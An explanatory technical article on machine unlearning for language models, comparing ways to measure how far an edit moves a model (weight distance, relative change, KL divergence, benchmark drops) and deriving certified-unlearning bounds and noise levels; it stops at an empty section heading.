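# How much a model should be changed during unlearning, and whether the limit should depend on its size

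## What unlearning is and why the size of the change matters

Machine unlearning means editing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Much current work concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models consist of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which makes the training text slightly more probable under the model. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, N. N is about 7 billion for Zephyr-7B and 34 billion for Yi-34B, two open models on which researchers have tested unlearning.

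Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have a company delete their data. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that this was workable for ordinary stored records, such as the links in a search engine. A model holds no such records, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find one training example among the parameters and delete it. Developers have since faced the same problem in trying to remove copyrighted books and hazardous knowledge. A method that edits the weights therefore changes many numbers at once, and somebody has to decide, if only by default, how far to change them.

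### The retrained model as the ideal

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset $D$ and must now remove part of it, the forget set $F$. The rest, $R = D \setminus F$, is the retain set. The current model is the original model, and the retrained model is what the developer would get by starting over and training on $R$ alone. The retrained model is the usual ideal for removing data because $F$ never influenced its weights. However, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that full retraining is generally infeasible for language models and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. Unlearning takes less computation. It starts from the original weights and changes them to try to make the model behave like the retrained one.

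Training involves chance (the starting values, the order of the data), so two retraining runs give two slightly different sets of weights. For this reason the formal definition compares distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, count a procedure as approximate unlearning if

$$\operatorname{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained model, $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ the distribution from which each comes, and $\tau$ a tolerance. Dist may be a distance between weights or between behaviours, for instance between the answers to some range of prompts. The tolerance $\tau$ looks like a limit on change, but it caps only the gap that remains between the unlearned model and the retrained one. How far the unlearned model may travel from the original is left open, and rightly so under this definition: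 if the forget set made little difference to training, the correct move is tiny, and if it made a great difference, the correct move is large.

Training examples differ in how much they affect a model's answers. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cat picture labelled "chair". A model can learn to answer "chair" if the picture is in its training data, but would not give that answer otherwise. An example's memorization score is the probability that a model trained with the example gives its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. The mislabelled cat scores high. An ordinary cat picture scores close to zero because the model can learn to recognise the cat from the other cat pictures, so it will still recognise the cat after perfectly unlearning that picture. Unlearning can therefore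 succeed without making the model fail on the forget set, and such a failure does not prove that unlearning succeeded.

### Removing knowledge, where no ideal is agreed

Many unlearning requests come without a complete list of the examples to remove. A developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons can collect some papers, but the same knowledge may appear in thousands of other documents, or be inferable from several harmless ones combined. Researchers disagree on what to call this task. Triantafillou and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for it and call the removal of given examples "untraining". Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, reserving "machine unlearning" for the removal of a given dataset's influence and using names such as suppression, editing or alignment for the rest. In the wider literature, "unlearning" still refers to both.

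For Triantafillou and colleagues, the ideal result of removing knowledge is a model that never trained on any example of the concept or behaviour, but they concede that it may be impossible in practice to identify all those examples. Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man to show why. A developer who removes only the copyrighted pictures leaves in photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes, while one who removes everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue removes far more than anyone wanted. It is also unclear what should replace the removed knowledge. Liu asks how a model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. Several answers are equally plausible, and they can lead to very different measurements of the distance between the unlearned and the retrained model.

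When the goal is to remove data, the distance between the original model and one retrained without that data offers, at least in principle, a non-arbitrary standard for how much to change the model. When the goal is to remove knowledge, the standard depends on where someone draws the boundary of that knowledge. Even with a well-defined forget set, it can be hard to see how much change is needed. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorized worked solutions to mathematics problems. Stopping it from answering those problems may require only a small change. But if the model gained a general skill in mathematics from the solutions, that skill has to be removed too, unless the retrained model would have acquired it from other data.

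Teaching a model to refuse is different from removing its knowledge. The developer trains the model a little further so that it declines certain questions or answers "I don't know". Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that removing hazardous knowledge is safer, because attackers can get round refusals with specially built prompts but cannot extract knowledge the model doesn't have. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), refusal alone does not show that knowledge has been removed. Output filters and instructions to pretend ignorance even more clearly leave the knowledge in place, because they change what users see without changing any weights.

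### How the common methods move the weights

Most methods that edit a language model's weights minimize a sum of two terms,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}.$$

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain loss rises when the model does worse on the retain set, or when its outputs or internal states on that set drift from the original model's. When removing knowledge, the retain set is text that represents what the model must keep. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to protect the rest.

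The methods differ chiefly in the forget loss:

- Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so that each step makes the forget text less probable.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced, also lowers that probability, but its push fades as the probability drops below its value under the original model.
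- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from Li and colleagues, acts inside the model. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes the internal representation of forget text (the numbers that one layer passes on to the next) towards a fixed random vector and holds the representation of retain text near the original model's.

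Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, since a log-probability can fall for ever. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that the gradient keeps roughly the same size even after the model has ceased to predict the unwanted label, so each further step moves the output by about as much as the last. The weights may at first come closer to the retrained model's and then run past them. For NPO, take a prompt from the forget set and its answer, and let $r$ be the probability of that answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss is then

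$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{F}$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 1$ it is about 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. NPO slows the movement, then, but puts no ceiling on it.

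The total distance comes from settings that developers choose for other reasons. If each step moves the weights $\theta$ by a learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient, then after $T$ steps

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert_2 \;\leq\; \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \nabla L(\theta_t) \rVert_2 .$$

A low learning rate or an early stop keeps the right-hand side small, while a large $\alpha$ penalizes changes that hurt the retain set. *QUAIL* (2026) gives typical learning rates for unlearning of $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, against about $10^{-4}$ for training Llama-3 (a family of open models from Meta), and typical values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 300. These settings are cautious, but none of them explicitly limits how far the model can move. The method in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to setting such a limit. It scales down the steps in layers that look brittle,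 so those layers move less in total. Its accompanying bound is informal and scales with the gradients that arise, so it doesn't fix a distance in advance either.

### Between too little and too much

Changing no weights removes no knowledge, and overwriting every weight with random numbers removes all of it, but much less extreme edits can also fail. A small edit may only hide the knowledge, which can then return after a little further training or when someone rounds the weights to save memory. A large edit may break abilities the developer meant to keep, as when gradient ascent leaves a model producing gibberish. For some targets, no edit size may work, because the smallest edit that removes the knowledge could be larger than the largest edit that spares the rest of the model.

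The main benchmarks do not show where such a region would lie, because they score the model's outputs. Yoon and colleagues describe four of them. TOFU, whose forget sets are biographies of invented authors, compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to right and wrong answers. MUSE compares the two models on privacy leakage, but measures memorization by how much the unlearned model's text overlaps with the original passages. RWKU tests real-world knowledge without a retrained model for comparison, and WMDP counts correct answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None of the scores they describe limits how far the parameters may move. Qiu and colleagues group the field's metrics into knowledge memorization, model utility, robustness and efficiency, with no category for the size of the edit.

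The question of a limit is open, and it includes both what to measure and how much change to allow. A developer could measure the change in the weights or in the model's behaviour, and these can differ. An output filter, for example, changes behaviour without changing the weights. Whichever measure is used, the limit has to be low enough to protect other abilities but high enough to allow an edit that removes the target. Liu raises a similar point about definitions of unlearning that include a tolerance, asking what level of unlearning is sufficient and who decides.

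How the limit should vary with N depends on how we measure the change. Suppose an edit moves every weight by $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The Euclidean distance between the old and new weights is then $\delta\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.84 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.84 for one with 34 billion. A fixed limit of 1 on that distance would allow the edit in the smaller model but not in the larger one, even though each weight moved by the same amount in both. A limit on how far each weight can move would treat the two edits alike.

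## Ways to measure how much a model has changed

Limiting how much a model changes requires a way to measure the change. Researchers have compared models by their weights, by the probabilities they assign to possible outputs, and by their test scores. Which of two edits is larger can depend on the measure used.

Each measure also needs a reference point, and much of the unlearning literature uses the retrained model. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) calls the Euclidean distance between the unlearned and retrained weights the "verification error", and *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, uses a layer-by-layer version of it. A change limit concerns the distance from the original model, so the formulas in this section compare the original and unlearned models unless stated otherwise.

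### Comparing the weights

Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the unlearned ones. The weight distance is

$$d = \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

The Euclidean distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning detects a change in any weight and takes almost no computation. It doesn't show where the change is, though. A distance of 1 could mean that a single weight moved by 1 or that a billion weights moved by about 0.00003 each.

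The weight distance grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so moving every weight by 0.00001, as in the earlier example, gives a distance of 0.32 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2.65 for one with 70 billion. Under a fixed limit of 1, the typical weight can move by 0.000032 in the smaller model but only by 0.0000038 in the larger one. A developer who uses the same limit for both models makes it about eight times stricter per weight for the larger one, perhaps without meaning to.

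Relative change removes this effect. For the weight matrix $W_\ell$ of layer $\ell$, it is

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert W_\ell - W_{0,\ell} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{0,\ell} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Euclidean length of all the matrix's entries taken together. If a typical weight is about 0.02 in both models, a move of 0.00001 is a relative change of 0.05% in both, because the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate. To allow this edit at every size, a limit on weight distance would have to rise with $\sqrt{N}$, while a limit on relative change could stay fixed. The unit therefore partly decides whether the limit "depends on size". Whether a 0.05% change does as much harm in the large model as in the small one is an empirical matter that neither formula settles.

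It helps to calculate relative change layer by layer, because a figure for the whole model can hide a large change to one layer. If a model has 80 layers of equal size and the edit changes one of them by 5%, the relative change of the whole model is $5\%/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.56%.

The spectral norm measures the most that the change in a weight matrix, $\Delta W = W - W_0$, can do to an input vector:

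$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2 = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\lVert \Delta W x \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}.$$

The spectral norm detects whether many small changes pull in the same direction. If every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix increases by 0.00001, the effects add together and the spectral norm of the change is 0.041. If each entry moves up or down by that amount at random, the effects mostly cancel and the spectral norm is about 0.0013. The weight distance is 0.041 in both cases. How the spectral norm behaves in wider layers matters for whether the limit should depend on model size. However, it reflects only the worst input, which real text may never produce. It also gives the same value to an edit that stretches one direction by 0.041 and to an edit that stretches a thousand directions by that much.

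A developer might instead count how many weights changed:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : \theta_i \neq \theta_{0,i} \,\}.$$

The share of weights that changed can show that an edit was confined to a small part of the model, but not how far those weights moved. It also depends on how the computer stores numbers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examined earlier reports that one kind of training alters only a few weights. In its experiments, the cause was bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, the values bfloat16 can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is lost to rounding. Repeating the training with 32-bit numbers produced models that performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

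The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions in which the matrix changed. Increasing every entry by the same amount, for example, is a change of rank one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) caps the rank in advance, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it with a cap of 16. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (an open model with 7 billion parameters) learned from synthetic news articles, its score for following instructions fell by 4.8 points with LoRA and by 14.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also learned less of the news with LoRA. On biomedical documents, the score fell slightly further with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. A cap on rank doesn't limit the size of a change, since even a rank-one change can be arbitrarily large. A tiny change can also have full rank if it adds a little random noise to every entry.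 Shenfeld and Pari's team found full-rank changes with every training method they tried, so rank did not distinguish the methods.

### Large distances that change nothing

Two sets of weights can lie far apart and still compute exactly the same function. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and pass on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Multiply a unit's incoming weights $w$ by a positive number $c$ (and its bias, if it has one), and divide its outgoing weights $v$ by $c$. The unit's contribution to the next layer is unchanged:

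$$\frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\; c\, w \cdot x) = v \,\max(0,\; w \cdot x).$$

If $w$ and $v$ both have length 1 and $c$ is 100, the new lengths are 100 and 0.01. The weights have moved by about 99, the incoming weights have a relative change of 9,900%, and the spectral norm of the change is also large, yet the network gives the same output for every input. Many current language models use gated units instead of plain ReLUs, but they can be rescaled in the same way, since one of the two matrices that feed a gated unit can grow while the matrix that follows it shrinks.

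*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) raises a similar objection about the order of hidden units. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but the distance between the old and new weights may be enormous. The paper therefore calls weight distance "common but flawed" and recommends comparing outputs.

This objection is strongest against distances to a retrained model, because two independent training runs are unlikely to put their units in the same order. Unlearning starts from the original weights and usually moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to reorder the units. Rescaling them doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in the rescaling direction, and a small step of plain gradient descent doesn't move the weights that way. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends distance-based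 measures as standard practice and points to theoretical work on logistic regression that uses the difference between the original and the unlearned weights. The defence is sound for logistic regression, which has no hidden units to rescale or reorder.

A developer can also use these symmetries on purpose. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, consider an attacker who has the weights from both before and after unlearning. The difference between them resembles the gradient of the forgotten data, and the attacker can use it to work out which examples the developer removed, or even to reconstruct them. Staying close to the original weights makes this easier. WARP therefore looks for a transformation $g$ of the weights that solves

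$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in F} \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f(x;\, g \cdot \theta),\, y) \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \beta\, \lVert g \cdot \theta - \theta \rVert_2^2,$$

while letting the loss on the retain set rise by no more than a small tolerance. Here $f$ is the network, $\ell$ its loss, and $\beta$ a constant of zero or more. The first term shrinks the gradients on the forget set. The second has a minus sign, so WARP rewards distance where a change limit would penalize it.

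One version of WARP rescales units as described above. The main version moves each layer's weights only in directions that barely affect the layer's outputs on the retain data, so it approximately preserves predictions on that data but not necessarily elsewhere. Maheri and colleagues added WARP to six unlearning methods for image classifiers. Test accuracy fell by 1.1 points with one method and changed by at most 0.4 points with the other five. They also scored an attacker who holds both the original and unlearned weights, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. WARP lowered that score from 0.659 to 0.533 for one method but only from 0.721 to 0.705 for another. A tight cap on weight distance would rule out much of this movement, even though the movement barely affects accuracy. The cap would also keep the weights close to the original ones, where the attack works best. This drawback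 matters mainly when outsiders can get both versions, as they can when a developer publishes the weights before and after unlearning.

Even without such tricks, the same movement in the weights affects some texts more than others. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, regard the squared weight distance as the natural measure of how hard a text is to unlearn, and *Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) uses average layer-wise distance in the same way for small image classifiers. But nobody knows this distance before unlearning, and estimating it for a large language model takes too much computation. Feng and colleagues instead add small random noise $\delta$ to the weights and see how much the model's predictions of the text change:

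$$\mathrm{MRD} = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta} \sum_{t} \frac{P_t(\theta) - P_t(\theta + \delta)}{P_t(\theta)} \,\right|,$$

where $P_t$ is the log-probability of the text's $t$-th token. They treat a text with a low score as hard to unlearn, because moving the weights a little barely affects it. If they are right, a single cap on weight distance would allow complete removal of some texts and stop short on others.

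### Comparing outputs and scores

KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible outputs. For prompts $x$ from a chosen set $S$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}_S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S} \left[ \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of output $y$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the unlearned model's. It is zero only if the models give the same probabilities on every prompt in $S$, so rescaling or reordering units leaves it at zero. $N$ doesn't appear in the formula. A limit on KL therefore doesn't become stricter or looser by arithmetic alone when the model grows, as a limit on weight distance does.

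The formula above is the forward KL. The reverse KL swaps the two models. Suppose the original model gives a forget-set answer a probability of 0.9, and all other answers are grouped together. If unlearning lowers that probability to 0.09, the forward KL is 1.85 and the reverse KL is 1.80. At 0.0009, the forward KL has risen to 5.99 but the reverse KL only to 2.29, and it can't pass 2.30 however far the probability falls. The forward KL is therefore better for detecting that gradient ascent is still pushing a probability towards zero. Developers also need to say whether the figure is per token or per response, since the KL of a whole response adds up over its tokens.

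Some papers report a KL divergence that does not directly measure outputs. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) uses it to compare the distribution of weight values in an unlearned GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters) with that in a retrained one. The divergence is 1,176,792 for gradient ascent, compared with 425 and 4,174 for the paper's own two methods, so gradient ascent pushed the weights far from where retraining would have put them. These values are not comparable with a KL divergence between answers, so a limit stated only as "KL below 1" would be ambiguous.

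Output KL misses changes that don't affect the model's outputs on the chosen prompts. If a model learns to refuse questions about a subject, the KL on those questions is large, although the knowledge may still be in the weights. Comparing activations, the numbers that layers pass to each other, may reveal some of what output KL misses. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) measures how far activations shift on both forget and retain data, alongside accuracy, to distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting.

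Benchmark scores are the easiest measure to interpret. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, define the drop in other abilities as

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big[ A(\pi_0, T_j) - A(\pi, T_j) \big],$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $T_1, \dots, T_M$ are tasks other than the one the model is learning. This detects the losses that users would notice, provided somebody has chosen tasks that cover them. It can miss large changes in probability. If the right answer to a four-choice question falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the other three share the rest equally, the model still picks the right answer and its score is unchanged, but the forward KL is about 0.79 (with the other three sharing the remainder equally beforehand too). Scores are also noisy. On 1,000 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a drop of one point may be chance. And as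 Shenfeld and colleagues point out, a drop may reflect only a mismatch in the format of the answers.

### Which measures predict lost abilities

If a limit is meant to protect the model's other abilities, the best unit is the one that predicts their loss. The most direct comparison comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability.

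To find out why, they used a network small enough to train about 500 times with each method. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing images. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to the lost accuracy. The $R^2$ of the fit is the share of the variation in lost accuracy that the curve accounts for.

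| Measure of change | $R^2$ with lost accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
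| Share of weights altered | no value |
| Rank of the weight change | no value |

Plain weight distance is missing from the comparison. The closest substitute is the Fisher-weighted version, which gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the outputs. For a very small change $\Delta$ it ought to do well, since

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} \mathcal{I}\, \Delta,$$

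where $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records that sensitivity. Its $R^2$ of 0.58 suggests that the approximation failed over the distances these networks travelled, or that the simplifications needed to calculate it lost too much. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes without lost accuracy and lost accuracy after small weight changes. (Weight distance could still be useful for predicting something else, such as whether unlearned knowledge comes back.)

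They also tested whether KL causes the loss. Since any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image, many sets of labels solve the task. They found the set closest in KL to the original network's predictions and fine-tuned the network on it. The network then lost even less than under reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that KL, or something closely tied to it, caused the loss in this small network.

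The evidence from language models is weaker. Forward KL still predicted lost benchmark accuracy, but with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They also repeated the supervised training on science questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and at each size high accuracy on the new task came with a substantial loss on other tasks. That comparison plots accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the others, so it doesn't show whether a given KL does more or less damage in a larger model.

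Chen and colleagues found a weaker link. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions and solve arithmetic puzzles. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and the drop in other abilities was 0.52. That corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit, which is not strictly comparable with the 0.71 because that comes from a quadratic curve. Reinforcement learning again had the smallest KL and the smallest drop, but between two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger KL did not always have the larger drop. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general knowledge, one kind had a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while the other had a KL of 48.4 and a drop of 28.9 points.

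The differences between tasks are a bigger problem for a single KL limit. Supervised training on instructions gave the same Llama model a KL of 61.1 and a drop of 26.2 points. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles gave it a KL of 70.6 and no drop at all. Any limit low enough to exclude the harmful edit would also have excluded the harmless one. Longer answers may explain part of this if the figures are totals over each response, but other evidence also points to something besides output KL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) notes that output KL alone doesn't fully predict forgetting, and measures damage to individual attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). In its tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, supervised training disrupted the heads more than reinforcement learning did.

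Penalizing KL during fine-tuning has also had mixed results. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation*, ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles lowered the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 37.2 to 23.9, but fine-tuning with a KL penalty lowered it only to 36.2. The penalty hardly helped the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, whose score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without it and to 27.6 with it.

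These studies support output KL over the weight-based measures as a warning of damage, mainly when comparing training methods on one task. They don't establish a limit that would be safe across tasks. They also all tested teaching a model something new rather than unlearning.

### On which inputs to measure KL

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because a language model has too many earlier abilities for anyone to list inputs for all of them. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that forgetting comes from changed behaviour on the earlier tasks, which KL on the current task doesn't capture directly. Its experiments with models that handle both images and text found serious forgetting under reinforcement learning as well. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in outputs on earlier data and penalizes KL there, which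 preserved abilities better than continuing ordinary training on that data.

For unlearning, the choice of inputs matters even more, because the edit is meant to change some outputs and leave others alone. When the aim is to remove knowledge, the KL from the original model should be large on prompts that require that knowledge and small on everything else. An average over all prompts can't show whether this is the case. Suppose 1% of the test prompts concern the forget set. A model with a KL of 6 on those prompts and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.06, and so does a model that has a KL of 0.06 on every prompt and has forgotten almost nothing.

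A developer therefore needs to measure change separately on at least the forget set and the retain set. The retain set should include material close to the target, such as ordinary biology when the target is biological weapons, since an average over encyclopedia articles could hide damage there. A ceiling on KL makes sense for the retain set, but on the forget set it could prevent the model from losing the targeted knowledge.

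A large KL on the forget set isn't always right either. When the task is to remove particular data, the retrained model may give the same answer as the original, as with the ordinary cat picture. The correct amount of change on an input is the KL between the original and retrained models, which may be close to zero. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* measures the KL between the retrained and unlearned models instead, and there smaller is better on every input. Without a retrained model, a large KL on the forget set shows only that the answers changed, not whether the new ones are right. A model that answers every forget-set prompt with gibberish would score very well.

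## How far the weights must move to match a model trained without the data

Nobody knows how far a large language model's weights would have to move to match a model trained without the data, unless they train that second model. For simpler models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a short proof gives an upper bound on this distance.

### A bound for strongly convex losses

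Suppose a developer trained a model on $n$ examples and must remove $k$ of them. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ examples. The original weights $\theta_0$ minimize $J$, and the retrained weights $\theta_R$ minimize the average loss over the remaining $n-k$ examples. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The loss on each example is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the weights by a distance $t$ changes it by at most $Lt$.
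- $J$ is $\mu$-strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and, at a distance $t$ from its lowest point, is at least $\mu t^2/2$ above the minimum.

(Both can hold only if the weights stay within a bounded region, since the sides of such a bowl keep getting steeper.)

The retrained weights fit the remaining examples at least as well as the original weights do. If $J$ is higher at $\theta_R$ than at $\theta_0$, the increase must therefore come from the $k$ removed examples, each of which counts for $1/n$ of the average. Writing $r$ for the distance $\lVert \theta_R - \theta_0 \rVert_2$, we get

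$$\frac{\mu}{2}\, r^2 \;\leq\; J(\theta_R) - J(\theta_0) \;\leq\; \frac{kL}{n}\, r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \leq \frac{2kL}{\mu n}.$$

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) proves this bound for a single deletion, and the same steps work for any $k$. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) states it without the factor of 2. For smooth losses, comparing gradients gives the tighter version. At $\theta_R$ the gradients of the remaining examples cancel out, so the gradient of $J$ comes only from the removed examples and has length at most $kL/n$. Strong convexity makes this length at least $\mu r$, so $r \le kL/(\mu n)$.

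Take a million examples, 100 deletions, $L = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$. The looser bound gives a shift of at most 0.02.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. If $L$ and $\mu$ stay the same, a larger model needs to move no further in total, so each weight moves less on average. A total shift of 0.02, spread evenly, moves each weight by 0.0002 in a model with 10,000 weights and by 0.00002 in one with a million. In this case, a limit on weight distance would not have to rise with $\sqrt{N}$.

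However, $L$ and $\mu$ may depend on the size of the model. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual assumptions about the loss break down when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. Its example is ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights to the total error. To keep the loss on each example from curving too sharply, the inputs have to be short vectors. The guaranteed curvature of each example's loss is then only $2\lambda/n$. Substituting this for $\mu$ cancels the $n$ in the bound and leaves $kL/\lambda$, so more data no longer shrinks the bound.

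The developer also has some control over $\mu$. When a loss is convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$. With a heavier penalty, deletions move the weights less, but the model is also further from the one that fits the data best.

### The noise in a certificate

Knowing that the retrained weights lie within 0.02 doesn't tell the developer where they are. Certified unlearning deals with this by adding random noise that hides the difference. Let $U$ be the weights that the developer publishes after unlearning, and $V$ the weights they would publish if they had trained without the deleted data and then added the same kind of noise. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

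$$P(U \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P(V \in S) + \delta,$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $V$ swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely in one case as in the other, apart from the one-in-a-million allowance. The definition comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person's data.

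If the two sets of weights are at most $\Delta$ apart before the noise, it is enough to add independent Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula. If the developer makes no other edit and relies on noise to hide the whole shift of 0.02, $\sigma$ is about 0.21. A slightly different formula in Neel and colleagues gives the same figure to two digits.

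The standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, does not depend on the number of parameters, $d$, but the length of the noise vector does. The squares of its entries add up to about $\sigma^2 d$, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 21 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 212 for one with a million. In the larger model, the noise moves the weights about 10,000 times as far as retraining would.

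The developer can add less noise by first moving the weights closer to the retrained weights. Neel and colleagues do this with gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the old weights. If $M$ is the greatest curvature of the loss, each step multiplies the distance to the retrained weights by at most $(M-\mu)/(M+\mu)$. With $M = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, a hundred steps cut a distance of 0.02 to about 0.0027, and the noise can shrink in the same proportion.

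Sekhari and colleagues take a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope:

$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n-k}\, \hat H^{-1} \sum_{i \in F} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_0).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\hat H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the average loss on the remaining data. They prove that the result lies within $2ML^2k^2/(\mu^3 n^2)$ of the retrained weights, where $M$ now limits how fast the Hessian changes as the weights move. Because $k/n$ is squared, the step helps most when deletions are a small share of the data. With $M = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, removing 10 of a million examples shifts the optimum by at most 0.002, and the Newton step leaves an error of at most 0.0002. In a model with a million parameters, the length of the noise falls from 21 to 2.1. For 100 deletions, the error bound is 0.02 with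 or without the Newton step.

The Newton step also requires the developer to store the Hessian from training. It has $d^2$ entries, or a trillion for a model with a million parameters.

### How many deletions the noise allows

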